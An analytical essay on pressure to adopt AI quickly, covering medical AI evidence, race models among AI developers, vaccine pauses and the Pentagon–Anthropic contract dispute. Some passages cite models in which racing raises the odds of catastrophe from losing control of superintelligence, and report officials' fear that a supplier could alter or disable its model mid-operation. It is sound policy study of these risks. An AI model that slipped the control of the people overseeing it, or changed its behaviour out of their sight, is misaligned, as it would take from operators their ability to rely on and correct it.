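The FDA's new policy relies on doctors to use their own judgment, but a doctor who overrules a correct AI is more likely to lose in court. Doctors may find it safest to follow the software whenever they are in doubt, and then they are no longer much of a check on it. Telling jurors about false alarms could help. In the brain-bleed case, when participants learned how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73 to about 49 percent. The drop was smaller in the lung cancer case.

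### The cost of waiting in breast screening

Some of the best evidence about what patients lose without AI comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial tested a method in which AI gives each mammogram a risk score, which determines whether one or two radiologists read it, and marks suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women, randomly assigned to this method or the usual one.

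The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance for counting AI as no worse, which was to rule out an increase of 20 percent.

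With AI, screening detected 80.5 percent of all cancers found at screening or in the following interval, up from 73.8 percent. False alarms did not increase, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

The higher detection rate, together with the numbers of interval cancers, implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, and even at the favourable end of the range there would have been only about 33 fewer. So most of the 76 would not otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. It is reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, since invasive cancers can spread.

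For a country that screens a million women a year, the central estimate implies about 210 fewer interval cancers for each year's screening with AI, with a range from about 620 fewer to about 320 more. Gommers and colleagues didn't report deaths, so nobody can reliably convert these figures into lives lost by waiting. The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain. Radiologists are in short supply, and a screening service that delays AI keeps them reading normal mammograms when they could be seeing other patients.

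MASAI also shows how hard a lawsuit over missing AI might be to win. A patient usually has to prove that better care would probably have made a difference. If AI prevents about one interval cancer in eight, a woman who had one after ordinary screening can't meet that test with the trial's average alone. But her lawyers could run the AI on her stored mammogram and show the jury whether it marked the tumour. The barge owners had no equivalent record to test. The hospital could answer that the AI on sale at the time was an older version, or that the AI would also have marked thousands of healthy women.

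The first women joined the trial in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026. Some of that time was unavoidable, because researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. But earlier reports from the trial had described the method as safe, and many Swedish regions had started using AI before the final results. That was a sensible compromise, since radiologists still read every mammogram. England has been more cautious. In February 2025 its government announced a further trial with nearly 700,000 women, which should give a much more precise estimate but will postpone the benefit for many of them if the Swedish estimate is right.

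### Devices with little testing behind them

Most AI devices on the American market have not been tested in a trial like MASAI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), whose title states its main finding, explains that most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The existing product may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of devices can reach hospitals without a good clinical trial.

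In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices. An FDA recall can mean correcting a device as well as withdrawing it. More than half of the recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

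Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent range 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch quickly, but they had no data on investor pressure and call for further study. Publicly traded companies may also sell more units and monitor them better, and both would lead to more recalls. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

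A later analysis found a weaker link with missing evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been subject to recalls:

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ren's team estimated that devices with no information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so the second is more a check on the first study's methods than a fresh test. Of the 43, 29 combined software with hardware, so some recalls probably had little to do with AI. The recall rate among software-only products was about 2 percent.

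An untested device may have faults that nobody has noticed, so a low recall rate doesn't prove that it's safe. Still, both studies support the conclusion that devices with less clinical evidence probably have more problems later, and that a large share of those problems appear early enough that a longer trial might have caught them.

Official pressure to adopt AI is a poor explanation for this, because both studies covered devices cleared by late 2024, a year before the HHS strategy. The 510(k) route doesn't require companies to test devices on patients before selling them, so companies have an obvious reason to avoid the cost of a trial. Adoption pressure could still make the consequences worse. If HHS paid hospitals for each AI tool they used, it would encourage them to buy from a market where many products have little evidence behind them.

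### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals adopted AI much faster than Swedish screening services did. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheap language model that anyone could download and adapt. Jiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first hospital announced on 10 February that it was using DeepSeek, 26 days after the release date they give for the model. Within another month there were 37 deployments in 33 of these hospitals, and by June there were 58 in 48. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025).

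Hospitals intended the model to help with diagnosis in 60 percent of the 58 deployments and to recommend treatments or drugs in 40 percent. Only 36 percent of the announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, 22 percent gave results, and 9 percent identified risks and ways to deal with them. A hospital may test a system without telling the public, so these figures don't show that the hospitals behind the other 64 percent skipped testing.

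Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, only two of them published before April. None tested a model as a hospital had installed it. When most of these hospitals began using DeepSeek, they could have learned very little from others' research about how well it would work.

Chinese medical researchers warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that hospitals were moving "too fast, too soon". They worried that if doctors relied too much on the AI model, its plausible but false answers could put patients at substantial risk. Wang and Zhou found in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* that Chinese regulation of medical AI was inadequate.

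There is also anecdotal evidence of benefit. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a doctor whose patient had consulted DeepSeek and questioned the treatment. The doctor was angry, but checked the guidelines and found that they had changed and the patient was right. A single story like this, or a single false answer, can't establish how often the model helps or harms.

None of these sources describes a fine or payment cut for hospitals that waited. Jiang and colleagues point to the model's low cost and open licence, which removed two of the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals. State media praised hospitals that adopted it, and the researchers who issued the warning thought social media discussion was adding to the pressure. The Wire China notes that local experiments have long been part of Chinese policymaking, so a hospital director might expect approval for trying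 something before national rules existed.

Hospitals had been slow to install language models before 2025 but rushed to do so within weeks of DeepSeek's release, and the fall in cost probably explains most of that timing. Prestige and official approval may explain why so many hospitals announced their installations so soon and with so little information about testing. Jiang and colleagues recommend extending regulation to the hospitals and companies that adapt such models. They also want hospitals to validate the models more rigorously and report the results openly.

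## How a penalty for lagging changes a race

The Chinese hospitals that rushed to install DeepSeek could read one another's announcements, but the threshold formula treats each organisation as deciding alone. When organisations watch their rivals, a delay penalty also changes what each expects the others to do, and that change can matter more than the size of the penalty.

### The race to build the first AI

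*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

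Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

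*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and an *e* of 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. If *e* rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and a disaster becomes as likely as not.

If an authority takes *D* from any team whose rival succeeds first, the rival's success is worth 1 − *e* − *D* to that team, just as if enmity had risen by *D*. The teams dislike each other no more than before, but each has more to lose by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss such a penalty, but their formula gives its effect. For two teams with an *e* of 0.5, a penalty of 0.25 lowers safety from 1 to 0.67 and raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 33 percent.

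Safety is lower with more teams. With five teams and the original *e* of 0.5, it is 0.4 without a penalty and 0.27 with the same penalty.

The model fits AI developers better than organisations that only use AI. Only one developer can be first, but fifty banks can all benefit from installing good fraud models. Adopters sometimes compete similarly, because money launderers look for the bank with the weakest checks. But where an adopter loses little by being second, a regulator that penalises the slowest can create a race that wouldn't otherwise exist.

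Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when every team knows how capable the others are. The winner's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so close races are the riskiest. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* narrows this result to highly decisive races, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, openness helps on balance, because rivals may discover that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile. A ranking like the Pentagon's, which shows project leaders how close they are and ties money to their position, seems likely to do the most harm when several projects are nearly level.

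### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one takes 8 and leaves 2. Speed costs a fast firm 4 in expected losses from failures. The table shows what a firm ends up with under three different rules:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 on a firm slower than its rival | Penalty of 2 on every careful firm |
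|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Careful, facing a fast rival | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, facing a careful rival | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both firms fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, it gets 5 instead of 4. Against a fast one, it loses most of the market but still gets 2, instead of the 1 it would get by going fast too.

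When the authority penalises only a firm that is slower than its rival, a firm still does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but it now does best to rush if its rival rushes. Both firms may stay careful and get 5 each, or both may rush and get 1 each. Neither firm can gain by changing course alone, so either outcome can last.

Whether both firms rush or both take care depends on what each expects the other to do. If a firm thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will rush, and the penalty for lagging is *D*, it does better to rush whenever *q* is greater than 1/*D*. With a penalty of 2, the firm does better to rush only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, but with a penalty of 10, any probability above 10 percent is enough. A large penalty can therefore start a race between two firms that would both prefer to be careful, and a rumour that one of them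 has shortened its testing might be enough to trigger it.

Penalising every careful firm leaves no such choice, because speed is now better against both a careful rival (4 instead of 3) and a fast one (1 instead of 0). Both firms rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each, even with the penalty, if both had stayed careful. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. A penalty that depends on the rival's speed never rules out mutual care, however large it is, because it doesn't apply while both firms are careful.

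The example assumes that speed only moves customers from one firm to the other. This understates the value of speed if patients or customers gain when everyone adopts sooner. If two fast firms shared a market of 20 instead of 10, each would get 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than each would get if both were careful. The break-even point is a market of 18. Before penalising delay, an authority should therefore ask whether faster adoption would produce new benefits or mostly redistribute existing ones. Better detection of cancer would be a new benefit, but one bank having a better chatbot than its rival might not be.

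### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy has done best. Reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but may lose everything in a setback. If everyone is reckless, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, and developers keep them with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of a setback. Recklessness is then better for the whole group if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which is true when *p* is below 33 percent.

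A reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so recklessness remains attractive to individual developers until the risk reaches about 78 percent. In a short race, regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range it makes developers worse off, and above it they are careful anyway. A penalty on the slower developer would raise the upper limit of the range, because a careful developer facing a reckless one would be even worse off.

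Han and colleagues also found a reason to encourage speed. In very long races, where each step brings a worthwhile return and the final prize is far away, caution can become the norm even when more risk would make developers better off. A delay penalty might help in those races. But the calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses. Counting harm to anyone else would lower the 33 percent limit, perhaps by a lot.

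States can behave differently from firms because they may want to beat a particular enemy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits unless it catches up, if hostility is moderate or it has little chance of winning. If hostility is high and it is not far behind, it risks deploying early. In this model, more hostility never reduces the danger. If a penalty for lagging works like hostility, it will do the most damage when it falls on a capable runner-up, the kind of organisation that a league table would spur on.

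Making the technology safer doesn't always help, because a state that has less to fear from an accident may deploy a more powerful version, just as good brakes can lead drivers to go faster.

Sharing knowledge can help under some conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The deal needs no outside enforcement because each side gets something it would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A supervisor could offer slow banks something similar by having faster ones share what they learned from failures, as Hong Kong's forum for banks partly does. This would reduce the disadvantage of lagging, which a penalty would increase.

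### Does the fear of disaster slow a race?

Competitors may not slow down even if a failure would be terrible for all of them, as Tan (2025) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a disaster would hurt a company equally whether it or its rival caused it, the harm appears on both sides of the decision to go first and cancels out. Making the disaster worse then makes the race more wasteful without deterring it.

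The two-firm example can produce a similar trap. Suppose both firms lose 4 if either rushes, and the loss is no larger if both do. A careful firm facing a fast rival then gets 2 − 4 = −2, but would get 1 by speeding up. Rushing is now the best response to a rival that rushes, even without a penalty from an authority. Tan's remedies are to make companies liable for the harm they cause and to share the prize, which makes going first less valuable and is almost the opposite of penalizing a firm for lagging.

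Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about states. In their model, halting development is in a state's own interest if it considers losing control of superintelligence bad enough. They disagree with Tan largely about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely or only changes who causes it. In Roussel's model, a careful state can still win, and its AI is then safe, whereas a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Caution can therefore prevent a catastrophe, which it cannot do if the rival is going to deploy a dangerous system regardless.

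Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual halt is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Sometimes both states would prefer to halt but each fears that the other will continue, as in the middle column of the table. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern for two companies when the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety research. The companies race when the danger is low and can hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Restraint is harder if companies can hide their progress, because one that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness about capabilities therefore makes restraint easier for these companies, which is another reason not to read Armstrong's warning about information as a general case for secrecy.

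*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though winning is, on average, worse for them than if nobody had built AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate". A firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

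*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three leading AI companies to the scenario used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In this version, a shared limit on the computing power they may put into making models more capable would stretch the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If one company adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, still leaves a risk of 54 percent.

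The percentages are as speculative as before, and Gan set the model's strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore estimates how strong competition must be to explain such a race, but can't show that competition is that strong. Its most relevant result for regulators is that audits and speed limits have different effects. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but lets each company go as fast as it likes.

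### Biologists in a hurry

Regulators cannot observe the enmity between two firms, but economists have measured how competition affects work whose quality they can check. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and a public database records objective measures of the quality of each team's result.

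Proteins that looked likely to be important attracted more competing teams. Biologists finished work on these proteins more than two months sooner than on the least promising ones, and their results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. Important proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first. Those groups spent longer on promising proteins. The comparison suggests that competition itself cut the time ordinary laboratories took by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

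Hill and Stein also asked 309 of these biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that nobody else was working on it. Yet the first group planned only about 3 percent fewer of the checks listed in the survey. Perhaps they would have worked harder or cut corners that weren't on the list, and they may also have disliked admitting that they would skip a check. An authority that counts completed checks could miss most of what people do to save time.

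Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. How well an AI adopter can recover depends on the kind of harm. A bank can replace a poor fraud model, much as a biologist can redo a protein structure, but it can't undo the harm to a rejected borrower whose business a loan would have saved.

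The biologists faced no official penalty, but they feared losing credit to another team. Hill and Stein note that their theory requires coming second to be meaningfully worse than coming first, since otherwise nobody has a reason to rush. A supervisor who shames the slowest bank might create such a reason. But customer complaints, worried lawyers or visits from examiners might also make a bank more careful than a laboratory.

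*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) describes an experiment that isolates the choice between guessing soon and gathering evidence. Students uncovered tiles on a grid, one at a time, and guessed whether most were yellow or blue. In one version they scored for every correct guess, and in another they scored only if no competitor had already guessed correctly. Students with a competitor uncovered fewer tiles and made more mistakes. In versions where students had to solve sums to uncover a tile, the results were inconclusive on whether competition made them work faster.

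That is fairly direct evidence that a penalty for coming second reduces testing, at least when testing takes time and the stakes are a few dollars. The students were unsupervised and couldn't harm anyone else. An organisation with a large testing budget could respond by hiring more testers, which the students couldn't do.

### Playing at an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play as companies in two-player races. The company that was further along at the end received a large prize. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the chance that they would lose everything if they won or tied.

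Contrary to the main predictions, people were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe development. If a player had just chosen safe development and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with nearly double the odds of the player choosing unsafe development next.

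The evidence on falling behind, which the study's title emphasizes, is weaker than the evidence on rivals. Both findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned, but the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. The finding about rivals was much more robust, and it fits the middle column of the two-firm table, where people rush if they expect others to rush.

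The experiment changed the risk of a setback but not the cost of losing, so it can't show what a delay penalty would do. Researchers could test that with a small change, giving some pairs no penalty, charging the slower player in others, and charging players for every safe move in the rest. If the two-firm example is right, some pairs in the second group should become careful and others reckless, while nearly everyone in the third should end up reckless.

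AI models would be a cheap but poor substitute for human players in such a test. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven models and found that the results varied greatly among them. Some models could reproduce the rules but made mistakes in tracking the score. Their choices could also change when the researchers described the same game differently.

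Evidence about real AI companies is thinner. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some internal and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because a shorter test reduces the safety margin only if it finds fewer faults. To find out whether competition was responsible, a researcher would need testing dates for many models, the dates of rivals' launches, and a record of faults that emerged later. Rivals' launch dates would be especially useful because a company can't easily time them to suit its own testing. Even then, the study would measure the effect of commercial pressure, and a regulator's penalty might have a larger or smaller effect.

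### China, the United States and adoption

Governments have begun to measure adoption too. In August 2025, China's State Council published its plan for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also asks for safeguards against false answers and discrimination, and for more tolerance of failed experiments, but it sets numerical targets only for adoption.

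American officials often cite China's speed as a reason to hurry. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called slow adoption a bottleneck. It also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their use of AI with that of rivals' security services and to adjust accordingly. Six months later, the Pentagon issued its order to treat slowness as the greater risk.

The American measures are partly a response to China, since their texts present them as one and the Action Plan created a routine for responding. The evidence that China's AI Plus is a response to the United States is much weaker. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024, well before the American documents, and the 2025 plan justifies it by productivity, new industries and better public services without mentioning the United States. Chinese leaders do think about American technology, and export controls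 on chips have given them reason to. But with growth slowing and the population ageing, the government would probably want factories and hospitals to use AI whatever the United States did.

Domestic motives also matter on the American side. The Treasury Secretary's warning about failure to adopt AI and Hegseth's impatience with slow procurement would both make sense in a country with no rivals. American defence secretaries were complaining about slow procurement long before anyone feared Chinese AI.

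The two countries' measures also cover different things. AI Plus is mainly a civilian programme. Putting an AI assistant on nine in ten Chinese phones may help the Chinese economy, but it doesn't make an American destroyer more vulnerable. The relevant comparison for the Pentagon is with the Chinese military, whose use of AI outsiders can see only in part. The 90 percent target doesn't measure that use, so it isn't a good reason for American officials to field a weapon sooner.

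Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely and cooperation on safety research harder, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy. When neither side can see how the other tests its systems, each may judge the other by its adoption figures, which governments are happy to publish because they look impressive. Those figures don't show whether the rival has cut its testing, which is what a careful country would most need to know.

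Restraint could achieve more if the two sides respond to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race. If that is right, American speed will cause some of China's future speed, and American restraint could slow both countries. If AI Plus is mostly about domestic growth, American haste didn't cause it and American restraint won't slow it much. The paper's argument is probably stronger for weapons and the most advanced models, where each military watches the other closely, than for office software and hospital scheduling.

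Even if China will move fast whatever the United States does, the United States may still do better to be careful. In the two-firm example without a penalty, a firm facing a fast rival does better to be careful because it loses less by falling behind than by rushing. For a missile defence system, the loss from falling behind could be enormous, and speed may well be worth the risk. For a system that sorts veterans' benefit claims, it is hard to see what the United States loses if China automates its own claims first. An official who cites China's speed as a reason to hurry has to show that, for the particular system, coming second would do more harm than the failures that extra testing would prevent. A penalty for lagging makes coming second the worse outcome for the official's own department, whether or not it is worse for the country.

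## Why pausing becomes harder

An official who fears coming second may deploy a system too early, but can still limit the damage by switching it off. A *pause* is a decision, made after work has begun, to halt a deployment or release for a time or until a condition is met. The ability to pause matters most when a fault has got past every earlier check.

### Stopping and not starting

Before a bank deploys a fraud model, its old rules are still running and nobody relies on the new system. A year later, it may have cancelled the old software, moved its analysts to other work and taken on more payments than they could ever check by hand. The threshold formula assumed that an organisation without the new system simply carries on as before. Switching off a system that people depend on has a cost of its own, *S*, so the organisation does best to keep it running whenever

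*p* < (*B* + *S* + *D*) / (*B* + *H*).

With a benefit of 1, a harm of 19 and no penalty for delay, the threshold for deploying was 5 percent. If stopping would cause a loss of 2, the threshold for continuing is 3/20, or 15 percent. The bank may therefore be right to keep running a system that it would have been wrong to install. Adding a delay penalty of 1 raises the threshold for continuing to 20 percent.

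Stopping causes customers a real loss, unlike the penalty, but an organisation can reduce that loss in advance. The regional bank in Hong Kong that kept its older monitoring running could switch off its new model without much loss. If a fallback like that cuts *S* from 2 to 0.5, the threshold for continuing falls to 7.5 percent when there is no penalty.

In an adoption metric, a pause also looks worse than a late start. A project that starts three months late shows up as a slightly slower rise. If the Pentagon suspended GenAI.mil for a week, its daily user count would fall to zero at once, and nobody would count the mistakes the pause prevented.

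A rule that treats non-use as harm can also shift the burden of proof. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a system has a serious fault, and that a certain kind of complaint is four times as likely if the fault exists. The chance of a fault rises to about 8 percent after one complaint, 25 percent after two, 57 percent after three and 95 percent after five. A manager who may stop the system when the risk exceeds 5 percent can do so after the first complaint. One who must show that a fault is more likely than not has to wait for the third, and one who must prove it beyond serious doubt has to wait for the fifth. If complaints arrive a month apart, the strictest standard allows four more months of possible harm than the 5 percent standard.

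Waiting for more evidence before pausing a system is sometimes right. A manager who pauses it after one complaint will usually find no fault. That rate of false alarms would be too high for a system that sends out ambulances, but it might be acceptable for one that drafts marketing letters.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

Vaccine regulators faced this choice in public during the COVID-19 pandemic, when delay was harmful. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. By then, people had received about 6.8 million doses, and six women had developed a rare combination of blood clots and a low platelet count.

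The pause lasted ten days. By the end, the agencies knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, among almost 8 million doses. They had also warned doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment that could make them worse. The CDC's advisers then compared the vaccine's risks with its benefits. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, they expected about seven cases of the clotting disorder and six fewer deaths from COVID-19. For women aged 50 and over, they expected one case and 394 fewer deaths.

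Those estimates support resuming vaccination, especially for older people, but they exaggerate the harm from the pause because they compare getting this vaccine with getting none. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5 percent of the doses given in the United States, and most people could get a different one. The pause probably did more damage to confidence in the vaccine. In polls by The Economist and YouGov, the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52 to 37 percent, though some of that fall would have happened anyway once people heard about the clots.

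The early warning was right. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

Europe had fewer alternatives when it suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots. Denmark stopped using it on 11 March 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed four days later. Vaccines were scarce and infections were rising. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the larger countries soon resumed. In 2021, the physicist Davide Faranda and colleagues simulated the interruption in France and Italy and estimated that it would cause far more deaths than the clots would, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. They called these estimates rough, and the actual harm depended on how quickly each country made up the missed injections.

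Britain kept using the vaccine but in April began offering people under 30 an alternative. The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre had estimated the vaccine's effects per 100,000 people over 16 weeks of low infection rates. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care and cause 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Stopping it for everyone would have spared younger people a small risk of clots but exposed older people to a much larger risk of needing intensive care.

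An organisation that uses AI can restrict a system in the same way if its records show which uses cause problems. A hospital that finds errors in an AI tool's readings of children's scans could stop using it for children and keep it for adults. This would harm patients and adoption figures less than switching it off completely. But the vaccine regulators could restrict use this way only because they had reports from millions of patients, sorted by age and sex. They were also free to act on six cases, before proving that the vaccine was responsible.

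### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier may also want to keep its product out of uses it considers unsafe. In 2026 the Pentagon took severe measures against one such supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

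On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally associated with sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally excluded it from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws.

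The government mainly argued that officers must be able to rely on their tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said its leaders had told officials to call for permission in real time if they wanted an exception to the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier embedded in military systems can't keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

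Anthropic answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government did not rebut the evidence Anthropic gave the California court that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

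The government has a good case that commanders shouldn't have to call a company in the middle of a battle. A commander knows things that a supplier doesn't, and whoever has the authority to stop a weapon should be able to see what it is doing. But the two limits existed only in a contract, and were more like the warnings on a drug's label than a switch the company controlled. If the Pentagon thought they were wrong, it was free to buy a different model, as the California court stressed.

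Courts have disagreed about whether it could go further. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The majority held that this law doesn't require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

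On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before. There was no clear sign of a decision by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

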